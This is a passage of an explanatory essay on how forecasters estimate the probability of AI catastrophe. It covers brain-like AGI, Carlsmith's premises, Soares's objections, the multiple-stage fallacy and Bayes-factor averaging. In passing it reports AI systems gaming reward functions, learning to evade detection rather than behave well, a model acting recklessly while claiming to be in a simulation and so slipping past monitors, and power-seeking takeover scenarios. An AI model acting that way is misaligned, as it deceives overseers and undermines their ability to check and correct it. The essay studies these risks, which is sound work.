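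Steven Byrnes, a physicist who became an AI safety researcher, also expects a new design but thinks it will be more dangerous. In Liron and Byrnes (2025), *Interview with Steven Byrnes on Brain-like AGI, Foom & Doom*, he puts his p(doom) at 90%, even though he expects language models to plateau. He predicts "brain-like AGI", which would use the learning methods that let people invent science and carry out large projects.

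Byrnes's *Foom & Doom 2* (2025) argues that today's language models are fairly nice because they get most of their ability from imitating human text. He illustrates this with guesses about the chance of a model giving a correct answer when asked for a difficult mathematical proof:

| Stage of training | Chance of a correct proof |
|---|---|
| Before any training | 1 in 10⁵⁰ |
| After learning to predict text | 0.1% |
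| After training on people's or AI systems' ratings | 1% |
| After training on tasks with checkable answers | 30% |

Learning to predict text improves the odds by a factor of 10^47, and everything afterwards improves them by only a further factor of about 300. Imitating human ability also brings human habits, including niceness that usually doesn't conceal a plot.

Byrnes thinks brain-like AI would have no such imitation built in and would instead learn through reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to do whatever increases a numerical reward. In his example, an observer without social instincts who sees a man queue for ice cream learns that queueing leads to ice cream, but doesn't start wanting to queue because the man does. An AI could likewise learn everything about kindness from watching people and use that knowledge only to manipulate them.

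The AI's goals would come from a reward function, the code that calculates the reward. Programs often exploit gaps between what this code rewards and what the programmer meant. For example, one program paused a game of Tetris indefinitely to avoid losing. Similarly, an AI punished for bad behaviour during training may learn to avoid getting caught instead of behaving well.

LeCun and Byrnes both expect a system that plans with a learned model of the world and pursues something that programmers specify. They disagree about whether programmers will know what to specify. Byrnes says there will be an empty space in the code for the reward function, and that nobody knows how to fill it so that the AI won't try to kill everyone. LeCun's guardrails raise the same difficulty, because somebody has to turn "don't harm people" into something a computer can check. An engineer could inspect and change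 an explicit guardrail more easily than learned behavior spread across a neural network. But nobody has shown how to write a guardrail that a very capable planner can't get around, so "safe by design" is still an aim.

Byrnes sees some hope of solving this. He thinks human genes build compassion into the brain's reward system with the equivalent of dozens to hundreds of lines of code, and he is trying to work out what those lines are. He also thinks programmers will choose an AI's basic drives directly. Yudkowsky's comparison with evolution has an extra step at which things could go wrong, because natural selection had to produce the drives before they could shape what people wanted.

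Both forecasts depend on language models falling short, which looks less certain than it did. The models have since solved open problems in mathematics, which is some evidence that they aren't a dead end. They could still lack something important, such as the ability to keep learning for months on a job. But a forecaster who based their probability of a new design on LeCun's or Byrnes's forecast should probably lower it a little.

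The design could also change gradually while people still call the systems language models. *Foom & Doom 2* warns that companies are relying more on training with checkable answers, which rewards success by any means. Byrnes expects this to erode the niceness that came from human text. The recklessness of Mythos 5 fits his warning, but Anthropic found that biased reasoning didn't become more common during reinforcement learning, and that adding alignment exercises to this training reduced such reasoning.

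### What a new design does to the estimate

Suppose a forecaster puts the risk of catastrophe at 30% if developers keep the present design and gives a 40% chance that they replace it before AI becomes dangerous. The estimate is then

0.6 × 30% + 0.4 × the risk under the new design.

| Risk under the new design | Estimate |
|---|---|
| 10% | 22% |
| 30% | 30% |
| 50% | 38% |

The chance of a new design lowers the estimate only if the forecaster expects that design to be safer, not just different or hard to predict. Even a perfectly safe replacement would only bring the estimate down to 18%, because there is still a 60% chance that developers won't switch.

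A forecaster can use the same calculation without choosing between LeCun and Byrnes. Suppose the risk under a new design is 1% if LeCun is right and 90% if Byrnes is right. (The 90% is Byrnes's overall p(doom), but he expects the new design to arrive, so his risk under that design should be close to 90%.) If the forecaster trusts both equally, the risk under a new design averages 45.5%, and the overall estimate rises from 30% to about 36%. A new design lowers the estimate only if LeCun's view gets more than about two thirds of the weight. Including the many possible designs between these two wouldn't make the new design safer by default.

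The replacement may not be safer. Companies usually adopt a new method because it is more capable, and they may learn how safe it is only later. They could also lose safety tools developed for language models. For example, Anthropic's investigators learned a lot by reading the reasoning that Claude wrote in words. That reasoning can be incomplete or misleading, but a system that planned in an internal code might leave nothing to read.

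Companies might instead switch because language models had become too hard to control. In that case, they would presumably choose the replacement partly for safety. A forecaster who expects a change for this reason has better grounds for lowering a risk estimate than one who only expects AI research to be surprising.

### A breakthrough in alignment

A breakthrough in alignment is the most hopeful kind of paradigm shift because, by definition, it would lower the risk. However, it might not come in time, and companies might not use it.

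Some past solutions came in time, such as higher-yielding crops and the agreement to protect the ozone layer. But steam boilers kept exploding for generations while engineers learned how to make them safe, and in 1865 an explosion on the Mississippi steamboat *Sultana* killed more than a thousand people. These cases don't provide a base rate, because people remember the dramatic ones. Still, they show that engineers have often needed to learn from failures, which is a problem if the failure could kill everyone.

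*If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* argues that people would probably fail even at that level of difficulty unless governments and AI companies took extinction more seriously. It quotes Evan Hubinger, who is more hopeful and doesn't expect people to fail if alignment requires only training away "easily detectable behavioral issues". The 2026 incidents make that condition look doubtful, because Anthropic failed to detect before release how serious the problems in its own models were.

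Another approach is to compare alignment with earlier scientific problems by how many years of work they took. A commenter on *How hard a problem is alignment* points out that a year of a researcher's work now achieves more than it did in the 1800s or 1900s, because findings spread faster, tools are better, and researchers can run alignment experiments cheaply. The commenter agrees that the uncertainty is very large, so the argument supports some hope of a solution but not a specific reduction in the risk estimate.

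A breakthrough is less likely to arrive in time if it is needed sooner. In a simple model where breakthroughs arrive at random, once every 30 years on average, the chance of at least one in the next T years is 1 − e^(−T/30), or 39% for 15 years and 15% for 5 years.

Now suppose AI makes alignment research three times as fast, so that the average wait for a breakthrough falls to 10 years. If dangerous AI is still 15 years away, the chance of a breakthrough before then rises to 78%. But if AI speeds up the development of more powerful AI just as much, the 15 years shrink to 5 and the chance falls back to 39%. AI therefore makes a timely breakthrough more likely only if it speeds up alignment research more than it speeds up the development of more powerful AI.

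AI already does some safety work that people couldn't do by hand, but it can make the same mistakes it is meant to catch. Anthropic used Claude to review 9.2 million records of its models' activity, which a filter had picked out from about 481 million. The review found no further incidents as bad as the four. But some of Anthropic's new monitoring systems, which look for sabotage and extreme recklessness in a model's written reasoning, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because they too would have accepted the model's claim that it was in a simulation.

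Byrnes doubts that this kind of supervision will work on the systems he expects. If an AI has spent six months building a company, a weaker AI can't judge one of its decisions without learning much of what it has learned. Checking a small sample of its work could take almost as much effort as redoing the project. Scott Alexander's hope that millions of AIs could solve alignment therefore depends partly on whether they work on systems like themselves or on systems that keep changing.

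Suppose a breakthrough would cut the risk from 30% to 5%, and has a 39% chance of arriving and being used in time. The estimate falls to

0.61 × 30% + 0.39 × 5% = about 20%.

This is only a fair discount if the original 30% assumed no breakthrough. Many estimates, including Alexander's, already give credit for future safety work.

### Delay is different from prevention

A paradigm shift can also lower an estimate just by delaying AI. If language models stall and researchers need a new idea, the chance of catastrophe by 2070 falls, but the chance that it ever happens may stay the same. Bensinger accused people who found early language models unthreatening of treating a reason to expect advanced AI later as a reason to expect that nobody would ever build it.

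In this example, advanced AI is certain to arrive eventually, and a delay lowers the chance of its arriving by 2070 from 90% to 60%:

| | Risk once it arrives | Catastrophe by 2070 | Catastrophe ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| No delay | 30% | 27% | 30% |
| Delay, with the time wasted | 30% | 18% | 30% |
| Delay, with the time used well | 20% | 12% | 20% |

In this simplified example, any catastrophe happens as soon as the AI arrives. If people don't use the delay to make the AI safer, the estimate for 2070 falls by a third even though the AI is as dangerous as before.

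Time can be very valuable, though. Bensinger's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* is deeply pessimistic, but he writes that he would be "outright optimistic" if he learned that advanced AI were 200 years away. Fifty years would reassure him much less, because he thinks even the minimum alignment work could easily take longer.

It is also unclear how long the delay would be if language models failed. One reader of Byrnes (2025), *Foom & Doom 1*, thought their failure would be a relief, since neuroscientists have long studied the brain without finding its main algorithm. A second reader replied that computing power has become cheap enough to try many ideas. This reader roughly estimated that the computation a human brain does in a lifetime cost about $200,000 in 2025 and would cost about $30,000 in 2030, but didn't think this alone justified more than about a 25% chance of success within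 ten years.

Byrnes guesses that brain-like AI will need only about as much computing power as a single gaming graphics card. If so, a long wait could end suddenly, because a small group could make the discovery when powerful chips were already widespread. Governments that had spent the delay learning to monitor giant data centres would be watching the wrong places. Safety researchers would also be unprepared if they had spent the delay studying language models and their methods didn't work on the new design.

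## Whether step-by-step estimates come out too low

Some of the lower estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe come from listing the steps that lead to it, giving each step a probability and multiplying. Nuño Sempere left open whether this method is biased towards low answers. The question affects whether to lower these estimates further for unknown unknowns, because a forecaster who was cautious at every step has already allowed for error and would be counting the same doubt twice.

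Slightly lowering the probability of each step can greatly lower the final estimate. Six steps at 95% each multiply to 74%. If the forecaster lowers each step to 85%, in case they have missed something, the result is 38%, already a discount of nearly half.

### Carlsmith's six premises

The best-known estimate of this kind is about AI systems with three abilities. They outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or persuasion, they make and carry out plans, and they understand what power over people would let them do. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, estimated the chance that such systems cause an existential catastrophe by 2070, meaning roughly that they drastically reduce how good humanity's future could be. Each probability in the table assumes that everything above it is true:

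| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Developers can build such systems at a reasonable cost | 65% | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems do seek power, causing over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
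| This grows until nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for scenarios that don't fit every premise. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. Greater confidence that such systems are coming can't explain the whole increase. Even if it were certain that developers could build them and had strong incentives to, multiplying the probabilities of the remaining premises would give only 9.9%. He must also have come to think the later steps more likely, or given more weight to other scenarios. A reader who thinks AI companies have since confirmed those two premises should start from about 10% rather than 5%.

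Carlsmith warns that people using this method may not change their minds enough when they imagine the earlier premises being true. They may also be reluctant to give any premise a very high probability, in which case every extra premise lowers the result. He calls the result a lower bound because catastrophe could also happen when a premise is false, for example if someone without strong incentives builds such a system out of scientific curiosity. But he adds that using very few premises can hide how much has to go wrong.

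As a check, Carlsmith regrouped the argument into three premises, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, which multiply to 4.6%. This should be a little higher than the six-premise result, because the shorter version doesn't require strong incentives and so covers more scenarios. He treats differences this small as noise. His low and high inputs gave results from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10%, depending partly on his mood.

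Carlsmith also tried, though only hazily, to lower the probabilities behind his 5% to account for two doubts. The whole picture felt to him like "a very specific way things could go", and he thought that such visions of the future are generally wrong. He also knew that the people he talked to most about AI were mostly people who already worried about it. Anyone who lowers his 5% because the argument may have missed something is repeating an adjustment he already made.

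### Where Soares disagrees

Nate Soares, in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, thought 5% was far too low. He put his own numbers into the three-premise version:

| Premise | Carlsmith | Soares | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers can build such systems by 2070 | 65% | 85% | 1.3 |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive | 35% | 95% | 2.7 |
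| Unsafe ones, once deployed, disempower humanity and cause an existential catastrophe | 20% | 95% | 4.8 |
| All three | 4.6% | 77% | 17 |

These are mostly disagreements about facts. On timing, Soares thought AI had already passed the specific hurdles that experts used to name, such as recognising images. Progress since then has mostly supported his view, but timing explains little of the gap.

Soares expects alignment to take longer than the time between the first sufficiently capable system and the first reckless deployment of one, though he doesn't claim that the problem is harder than anything people have solved before. He also expects developers under pressure to deploy systems with visible flaws. If an AI drew up plans to kill everyone, he thinks they would retrain it until the plans stopped appearing. Carlsmith thought such a discovery would cause much more alarm than Soares expects,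 and he expected years of useful work on alignment along the way.

Carlsmith and Soares disagree most about what happens after deployment. Carlsmith puts a lot of weight on the possibility that an AI disaster will cost over a trillion dollars, stop short of a takeover and frighten governments into acting. Soares thinks few systems would be capable enough to cause such a disaster but not capable enough to kill everyone. He also wouldn't expect much of a response, since covid cost around ten trillion dollars and he doubted it would end even the riskiest research on viruses. Carlsmith answered that the much smaller nuclear accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl changed what societies were willing to build, and that an AI that killed 50 million people could well lead to bans. Soares agreed that 50 million deaths might be enough, but doesn't expect an accident of that size. The AI break-ins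 of 2026 were far too small to settle the disagreement.

Soares also objected to the method, because someone who tries to look reasonably uncertain will give each step a probability near 50%, which pushes the final estimate towards 1 in 2ⁿ for n steps. That is 1.6% for six steps and 12.5% for three. Carlsmith's 5% is between the two, and Soares worried that it mostly reflected the number of steps.

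If that were the whole explanation, Carlsmith's three-premise version should have come out near 12.5%, and it didn't. This is only weak evidence against Soares, because Carlsmith was used to thinking in six premises and had tried to make the versions agree. When Soares assigned his own probabilities to all six premises, he got 69%, eight points below his three-premise figure, and suspected that he had made the same mistake.

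The method probably explains some of the gap between the two estimates, but disagreement about the facts explains more. If multiplying probabilities had cut Carlsmith's estimate to a third of what it should have been, the corrected figure would be about 15%, still far below 77%.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

Yudkowsky named this problem the "multiple stage fallacy" about ten years ago, as Max Harms recalls in *Bentham’s Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*. The name can mislead, because the multiplication itself is valid. For any three steps A, B and C,

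P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B if A) × P(C if A and B).

This holds whether or not the steps are independent. Mistakes come from putting the wrong numbers into the rule, or from treating the probability of one way of reaching the conclusion as the probability of the conclusion itself.

The most common mistake is failing to condition each step on the earlier ones. If a jar of jelly beans is equally likely to be all red, all green or all blue, the chance of drawing 100 blue beans in a row is 1/3, because once one bean turns out to be blue, the rest must be blue too. Someone who ignores this and multiplies 1/3 by itself 100 times gets practically zero.

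The steps towards an AI disaster can have a common cause too. Suppose a disaster requires a company to deploy a dangerous system, safety tests to miss the danger, and governments to fail to contain the damage. Suppose also that the world is equally likely to be careless or careful about AI, and that each of these failures has a 90% chance in a careless world and a 10% chance in a careful one. Considered alone, each failure has a 50% chance, and multiplying gives 12.5%. But if a company has deployed a dangerous system, the world is probably careless. The chance that the tests miss the danger is then 82%, and if they do, the chance that governments fail is 89%. The right answer is

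0.5 × 0.82 × 0.89 = about 36%,

or almost three times as much.

The forecaster Nate Silver made this mistake in 2015, when he put Donald Trump's chance of winning the Republican nomination at about 2%. Silver imagined six stages and gave Trump roughly a 50% chance of surviving each. But a candidate who gets through three stages is probably stronger than people thought, and so more likely to get through the next. Soares makes a similar point about AI. If the first stages someone predicted come to pass, that person was probably right about something important, and the later stages should become much more likely. Carlsmith agrees in part, but he doubts that the difficulty of alignment has much to do with when powerful AI arrives or how well governments respond.

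Some estimates also treat optional steps as required. *The Economics of p(doom)* avoids this by adding two routes together. In *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), p₁ is the chance of transformative AI and p₂ the chance that it then takes over. A takeover ends well only if the AI is both well aligned and corrigible, meaning that it accepts correction. There are therefore two ways for it to end badly, with chances p₃ and p₄:

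p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄.

If p₁p₂ is 50% and p₃ and p₄ are both 40%, a forecaster who stopped after p₃ would report 20%, while the two routes together give 32%. Other routes don't involve an AI takeover. Sienicki and Sienicki include harmful use by people, failures inside organisations and competition that pushes companies to deploy too early (*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, 2026). They warn that a single product of factors such as capability and autonomy hides the differences between these routes.

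The other mistake is avoiding extreme probabilities. Suppose catastrophe has a 90% chance, and someone divides it into 20 steps. On average, each step needs a conditional probability of about 99.5%. A person who feels that nobody should be more than 95% sure of anything about the future will give each step at most 95%, and so will estimate the chance of catastrophe at 36% or less.

This mistake can also exaggerate the danger. Harms imagines someone who gives humanity a 99% chance of surviving superintelligence in each of the next hundred years. Together, those estimates imply a 63% chance that AI kills everyone within the century, even though 99% sounds modest for a year like 2093, which nobody knows much about.

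Multiplying can still be useful when a prediction requires several unlikely things. Carlsmith's example is a prediction that, shortly after winning the lottery, you will be struck by lightning while a shark is eating you. Anyone who considered this as a single event would probably overestimate its probability. A chief executive's detailed plan for a company can look just as specific, but its steps are linked because the same person chose them and will push for them. Carlsmith therefore thinks a skilled forecaster divides an argument where its uncertainties are separate. He considers three premises close to the minimum for AI, because people can reasonably have different doubts about whether powerful AI arrives, whether alignment is hard and whether humanity fails to cope.

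### Many ways to fail, or many ways to be safe

Soares thinks the remedy is to break survival into required steps as well. In his example, humanity needs at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy alignment problem and a competent research culture. Someone might give these 50%, 75% and 60% (not Soares's own numbers), which multiply to a 22.5% chance of survival. The same cautious person could get 5% for catastrophe from Carlsmith's list and 22.5% for survival from this one. The two should add to 100%, so at least one list is badly incomplete.

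Carlsmith objected that survival doesn't strictly require all three, since people might survive with less than 20 years, or a mediocre research culture might be enough if the problem is easy. If meeting all three guaranteed survival, and the chance of survival were 20% when at least one failed, the 22.5% would become 22.5% + 77.5% × 20%, or 38%.

The political writer Richard Hanania takes the opposite view in *AI Doomerism as Science Fiction*, that catastrophe requires every objection to be wrong. Suppose there are ten objections to the argument for catastrophe, each with only a 20% chance of being right. The chance that all ten are wrong is 0.8¹⁰, or 11%, so the argument probably fails even though each objection is unlikely to be right.

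The calculation assumes that the objections are independent. If they tend to be right or wrong together, the argument for catastrophe does much better:

| How the ten objections are related | Chance that all ten fail |
|---|---|
| Independent | 11% |
| Five pairs, each right or wrong as a pair | 33% |
| Two groups of five, each right or wrong as a group | 64% |
| All right or all wrong together | 80% |

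Objections can also exclude each other, which lowers the chance that they all fail. If two objections each have a 20% chance of being right but can't both be right, the chance that both fail is 60%, compared with 64% if they were independent.

Hanania also lists eight actual objections, with probabilities that he says he made up. They range from 10% for AI being benevolent to 35% for AI research stagnating indefinitely, and the chance that all eight fail is 12%. He admits that some overlap. The objection that AI won't seek power unless programmers build that in is arguably part of the objection that alignment is easy, and "diminishing returns to intelligence" is close to "we misunderstand intelligence". Dropping the less likely objection from each pair raises the 12% to 22%. AI has also improved so quickly since he wrote the list that a 35% chance of indefinite stagnation looks too high.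 Dropping that objection too raises the figure to 33%.

Hanania thinks there are more ways to split objections than to combine them, so a longer list would make the case for catastrophe look weaker. But splitting "alignment is easy" into ten ways of solving alignment doesn't make alignment any easier. The ten probabilities would have to combine to the 30% he started with, unless the exercise turned up a solution he hadn't considered.

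An objection can also be right without preventing catastrophe. For instance, very intelligent AI might have only a small advantage over people and still win because there were billions of copies. If each of the ten objections had a 20% chance of being right, and a right objection prevented catastrophe only half the time, the chance of catastrophe would be 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%.

(Hanania ends with a figure of 4%, which is easy to misread. It is the chance that AI will end humanity and that people could do something about it. His chance that AI ends humanity is the 12%.)

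A commenter replied that anyone could reverse the calculation. If there are ten independent ways for AI to kill everyone, each with a 20% chance, then the chance that at least one happens is 89%. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) has a list that could be used this way. It divides the ways AI could lead to the death of all or almost all humans into five. Four involve an intent to kill, by states, institutions, individuals or the AI itself, and one does not. Critch and Tsimerman point out that humanity has to avoid all five to survive. That is true by definition, so it doesn't support any particular probability. If each pathway had a 10% chance and they were independent, the total risk would be 41%, but if they could only happen together, it would be 10%.

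Both pictures are probably partly right. Nearly every route to an AI catastrophe requires that AI becomes powerful and that people fail to stop the damage, so multiplying those probabilities makes sense. Misuse, misaligned goals and a gradual loss of control are alternative routes, so the estimate should use the chance that at least one of them happens. For example, if the shared conditions have a 60% chance of being met, and each of three independent routes then has a 20% chance, the risk is 0.6 × (1 − 0.8³), or 29%. Multiplying all four numbers as if every route were a required step would give 0.5%.

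### Adelstein's five stages

Matthew Adelstein, the philosophy blogger whom Harms answers, reached his 2.6% by the same reasoning as Hanania but took more care to condition each stage on the others. He lists five things that could prevent misaligned AI from killing or disempowering everyone, and each probability assumes that the things above it have failed:

| What prevents catastrophe | Probability | Risk that remains |
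|---|---|---|
| Nobody builds superintelligent agents | 10% | 90% |
| Ordinary training methods make them safe enough | 70% | 27% |
| More sophisticated alignment methods work | 70% | 8.1% |
| People catch dangerous AI, shut it down and ban it | 60% | 3.2% |
| AI can't defeat humanity | 20% | 2.6% |

Adelstein agrees that Silver committed the multiple-stage fallacy. He thinks his own case is different, because even if AI turned out misaligned and nobody had seen a warning, human extinction would be far from guaranteed.

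Harms replies that calling a number conditional doesn't make it conditional. Some of Adelstein's reasons for expecting sophisticated methods to work, such as steering an AI's drives by rewarding good behaviour, are also his reasons for expecting ordinary training to work. The failure of ordinary training would therefore weaken those reasons. If this lowers the chance that sophisticated methods work from 70% to 40%, the estimate doubles to 5.2%.

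Harms argues that a shutdown would save humanity only if the AI was frightening and people noticed, united against it, won, and banned the technology more or less permanently. If each of these five steps has an 80% chance, the chance of all of them is 33%, not 60%. But Harms risks making the mistake he accuses Adelstein of, since governments that had united against an AI would be more likely to win and to agree on a ban afterwards. The 33% is probably too low, though Harms's example does show that a single row of a table can contain several steps.

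The 20% chance that AI can't defeat humanity also needs to change, because it applies only after people have failed to catch the AI or to stop it. One of Adelstein's reasons for the estimate is that an AI might need experiments that it couldn't run in secret. Harms asks why the AI would still need secrecy at that stage.

If we accept all three criticisms, using 40% for sophisticated methods, 33% for a shutdown and 5% for AI being unable to win, the estimate becomes

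0.9 × 0.3 × 0.6 × 0.67 × 0.95 = about 10%.

That is four times Adelstein's figure, but far from the certainty of Yudkowsky and Soares. To reach that certainty, Harms would have to change the 70% for ordinary training. The disagreement over that number is about how AI works, and he says it is the one they are least likely to resolve.

Harms would prefer only two stages: whether anyone builds superintelligence, and whether it turns out fine if they do. Adelstein's numbers imply a 2.9% chance of catastrophe if someone builds it (2.6 ÷ 90). Harms thinks anyone below 5% on that question is overconfident or uninformed. Even if his threshold is wrong, the two-stage version is a useful check, because Adelstein can ask himself whether he would have said 2.9% if asked directly and, if not, which of his own stages he would change.

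### What the lists leave out

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026) develop a method like Adelstein's in more detail in *AI Survival Stories*. They start from four ways humanity could survive. Scientific barriers could stop AI from becoming extremely powerful, or people could ban the research. If extremely powerful AI does arrive, its goals could keep it from destroying humanity, or people could reliably detect and disable the dangerous systems. The three philosophers compare these to layers of Swiss cheese, since disaster happens only if every layer fails. If each layer had a 50% chance of failing once the previous ones had failed, the risk would be about 6%. But if one weakness, such as a race between countries, affected several layers at once, the later layers would be more likely to fail. Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, also criticises the use of such "linear" models of risk.

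Leonard Dung, in *Estimating the Probability of AI Existential Catastrophe*, points out that this method and Carlsmith's err in opposite directions. A list of routes to disaster may leave some out, so it gives a lower bound on the risk, while a list of ways to survive gives an upper bound for the same reason. Dung recommends using both. If a forecaster's routes to disaster add up to 10%, but the probability that all the ways to survive fail is only 6%, the forecaster has made a mistake. The bounds hold only if the probabilities on each list are right, so Carlsmith's 5% could still be too high if he overestimated the probability of some of his premises.

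Adelstein's list doesn't give an upper bound on the probability of AI catastrophe in general, because some items on it, such as alignment, wouldn't prevent misuse and the other dangers he estimates separately at about 8%.

Dung's example of a missing way to survive is a world with many superhuman AI systems, some of them misaligned, where each is kept from taking over by the others. Cappelen and colleagues were happy to add this to their list. They accept that their method gives an upper bound, but doubt that it is much too high, and compare it to estimating whether a friend will come to a party. You list the obvious reasons for staying away, such as illness or a cancelled babysitter, and it would be odd if the friend stayed away for a reason not on the list. The analogy is somewhat weak, because people have long experience of guests missing parties and none of superintelligence. The list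 of ways to survive had also just proved incomplete, since Dung's example was a fifth item added to the original four.

Whether omissions make an estimate too low or too high depends mostly on the estimate itself. Let s be the risk from the listed steps, u the fraction of that risk that unlisted obstacles would remove, and v the chance of disaster by an unlisted route if the listed one doesn't happen. The corrected risk is

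s × (1 − u) + (1 − s) × v.

Suppose a step-by-step estimate puts the probability of catastrophe at s, unlisted obstacles would prevent a fraction u of those catastrophes, and unlisted routes would lead to catastrophe in a fraction v of the other cases. The estimate is too low when (1 − s) × v is larger than s × u. With Adelstein's 2.6%, u would have to be about 37 times as large as v for the two effects to cancel out. Even if unlisted obstacles halved that estimate, a v of 2% would bring the total to 3.2%. With Soares's 77%, v would have to be more than three times as large as u to raise the estimate. If u and v are equal, accounting for both raises any estimate below 50% and lowers any estimate above it.

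Some obstacles would block every route, including the unlisted ones. A lasting worldwide ban on advanced AI, for example, would prevent most kinds of misuse as well as a takeover. If u applies to both parts of the sum, the corrected risk is (1 − u) × (s + (1 − s) × v). With Adelstein's 2.6%, a u of 20% and a v of 5%, the corrected risk is about 6%, so the unlisted routes still raise the estimate more than the obstacles lower it. With the same s and u, the obstacles would have the larger effect only if v were below about 0.7%.

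Carlsmith doubts that his premises leave out as much as half of the risk from power-seeking AI, so his 2021 estimate of 5% would imply a total below about 10%. A forecaster who wants to apply a further discount for unknown unknowns should first calculate the product of the steps without the doubts already built into them. Carlsmith never published that number, so nobody else can tell how much those doubts lowered his estimate.

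## Whether the arithmetic of a discount holds up

Most people who lower an estimate of AI catastrophe don't show their working, but the blogger Liam Robins has shown it twice. In June 2025 Robins reported a 2.76% chance that AI would doom humanity by 2040. By the summer of 2026 the estimate had risen to 17.42%, mostly because Robins had decided that the earlier way of discounting was wrong.

### Multiplying by 0.09

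Robins started with eleven claims, each of which, if true, would be a reason not to expect doom. For example, Robins gave a 15% chance that AI able to outperform people at all significant intellectual tasks won't arrive by 2040, a 30% chance that intelligence brings moral goodness, and a 50% chance that the most powerful AI won't try to take over. Together, the eleven probabilities gave an inside-view estimate of 30.63%, which Robins later corrected to 37.5%.

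Robins thought this was far too high and multiplied it by three "Bayes factors": 0.75 because past predictions of doom had failed, 0.2 because superforecasters thought doom very unlikely, and 0.6 because AI developers and government officials seemed calm. Their product, 0.09, reduces 30.63% to 2.76% and the corrected 37.5% to 3.38%.

A Bayes factor is the probability of seeing some evidence if a hypothesis is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the hypothesis is false. A factor of 0.2 means that superforecasters are five times as likely to give such low estimates in a world that is safe as in one that is doomed. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by this factor, and Robins multiplied the probability. A probability of 37.5% is odds of 3 to 5, or 0.6, so the right calculation is

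0.6 × 0.09 = 0.054, and 0.054 ÷ 1.054 = 5.1%.

The mistake makes little difference to a low estimate and a huge difference to a high one:

| Inside view | Probability × 0.09 | Odds × 0.09 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9% | 1.0% |
| 37.5% | 3.4% | 5.1% |
| 90% | 8.1% | 45% |
| 99% | 8.9% | 90% |

A reader of the 2025 calculation pointed out that these factors could only produce an answer between 0% and 9%. Robins would have reported 9% even if certain of doom on the inside view. The method also fails if we apply it to survival. Evidence that multiplies the chance of doom by 0.09 should multiply the chance of survival by 1 ÷ 0.09, or about 11, and 11 times 62.5% is nearly 700%. Using odds instead gives a 94.9% chance of survival, which together with the 5.1% chance of doom adds up to 100%.

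The one way to make sense of multiplying a probability by 0.09 is to set w to 9% and r, the fallback probability, to zero in the formula estimate = w × p + (1 − w) × r. Robins would then have been 91% sure that the inside view was wrong, and would have put the risk from AI at zero if it was. None of the three reasons supports a risk of zero, and the superforecasters didn't estimate zero either.

### Counting the same reassurance more than once

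Multiplying Bayes factors is correct only if each piece of evidence adds something new. Superforecasters know that past predictions of doom have failed, and many start from that record. They can also see whether company heads and officials look worried. If the factor of 0.2 already includes the failed predictions, the odds become 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.072, and the estimate is 6.7%. If it also includes insiders' calm, the estimate is 10.7%, more than three times what Robins reported.

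The factor of 0.2 is also hard to justify on its own. Robins would need to think that superforecasters would probably notice if doom were coming and raise their estimates. If they would give much the same numbers either way, because they rely on how often past disasters happened, the factor should be close to 1.

In 2026 Robins dropped the factors for failed predictions and calm insiders. Robins now thought that most past prophets of doom were cranks or religious zealots, and that leading experts had warned of extinction from their own field only for nuclear weapons and AI. That is a fair reason to give the record less weight. (Robins also relied on the disputed "anthropic shadow" argument, that nobody could be around to observe a past extinction.)

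Dropping the factor for insiders is more complicated, because by 2026 many of them were no longer calm. Suppose insiders have a 90% chance of seeming calm if AI is safe. A factor of 0.6 then means they have a 54% chance of seeming calm if it isn't. They would therefore seem alarmed in 10% of safe worlds and 46% of unsafe ones, so their alarm has a Bayes factor of 4.6. Anyone who thought the 0.6 was right in 2025 should have multiplied the odds of catastrophe by about 4.6 when the warnings came, rather than just removing the 0.6. Robins avoids this by saying the 0.6 was naive from the start, since people can see a danger and carry on anyway, but in that case the warnings are weak evidence too.

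### Two ways to average

The inside view had meanwhile risen to 42.22%. The old method would have turned that into 3.8%, so new evidence explains less than half a percentage point of the 14-point rise in Robins's final estimate. The rest came from a new way of deferring to superforecasters, whose median for a catastrophe by 2050 was 0.88% in a survey from May and June 2026. Robins gave that figure 60% of the weight:

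0.6 × 0.88% + 0.4 × 42.22% = 17.42%.

This is a linear average, which averages the probabilities themselves. Another common method is to average the log-odds, which means converting each probability to odds, taking the logarithms, averaging those and converting back. Robins's 42.22% is odds of 0.731 and the superforecasters' 0.88% is odds of 0.00888. With the same weights, the combined odds are

0.731^0.4 × 0.00888^0.6 = 0.052,

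which is a probability of 4.9%. Robins could have reported either 17.4% or 4.9% without changing anyone's estimate or how much anyone was trusted.

The result also depends heavily on the weights, and Robins admits that the 60% given to superforecasters is largely arbitrary. If they get 40%, the linear average is 25.7% and the log-odds average is 11.1%. If they get 80%, which is how Robins described the 2025 approach, the averages are 9.1% and 2.1%. Reporting 17.42% to two decimal places implies too much precision, because the result ranges from about 2% to 26% depending on the weights and the type of average.

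Log-odds averaging makes most sense when people have different evidence about the same question and each has used theirs sensibly. Samotsvety's forecasters combine their own estimates in essentially this way. A linear average makes more sense when one source may be badly wrong and nobody knows which. It is a reasonable choice here because Robins was worried about this kind of error. Robins wrote that deferring to superforecasters almost completely is right if they are well calibrated on AI, but that they may be biased towards neglecting the risk.

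The calculation assumes that whenever the superforecasters are wrong, Robins's inside view is right, but both could be wrong. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the superforecasters are right, a 20% chance that Robins is, and a 20% chance that neither is and the true risk is 10%. The estimate is then 0.5% + 8.4% + 2%, or about 11%.

### Whether the two estimates are of the same thing

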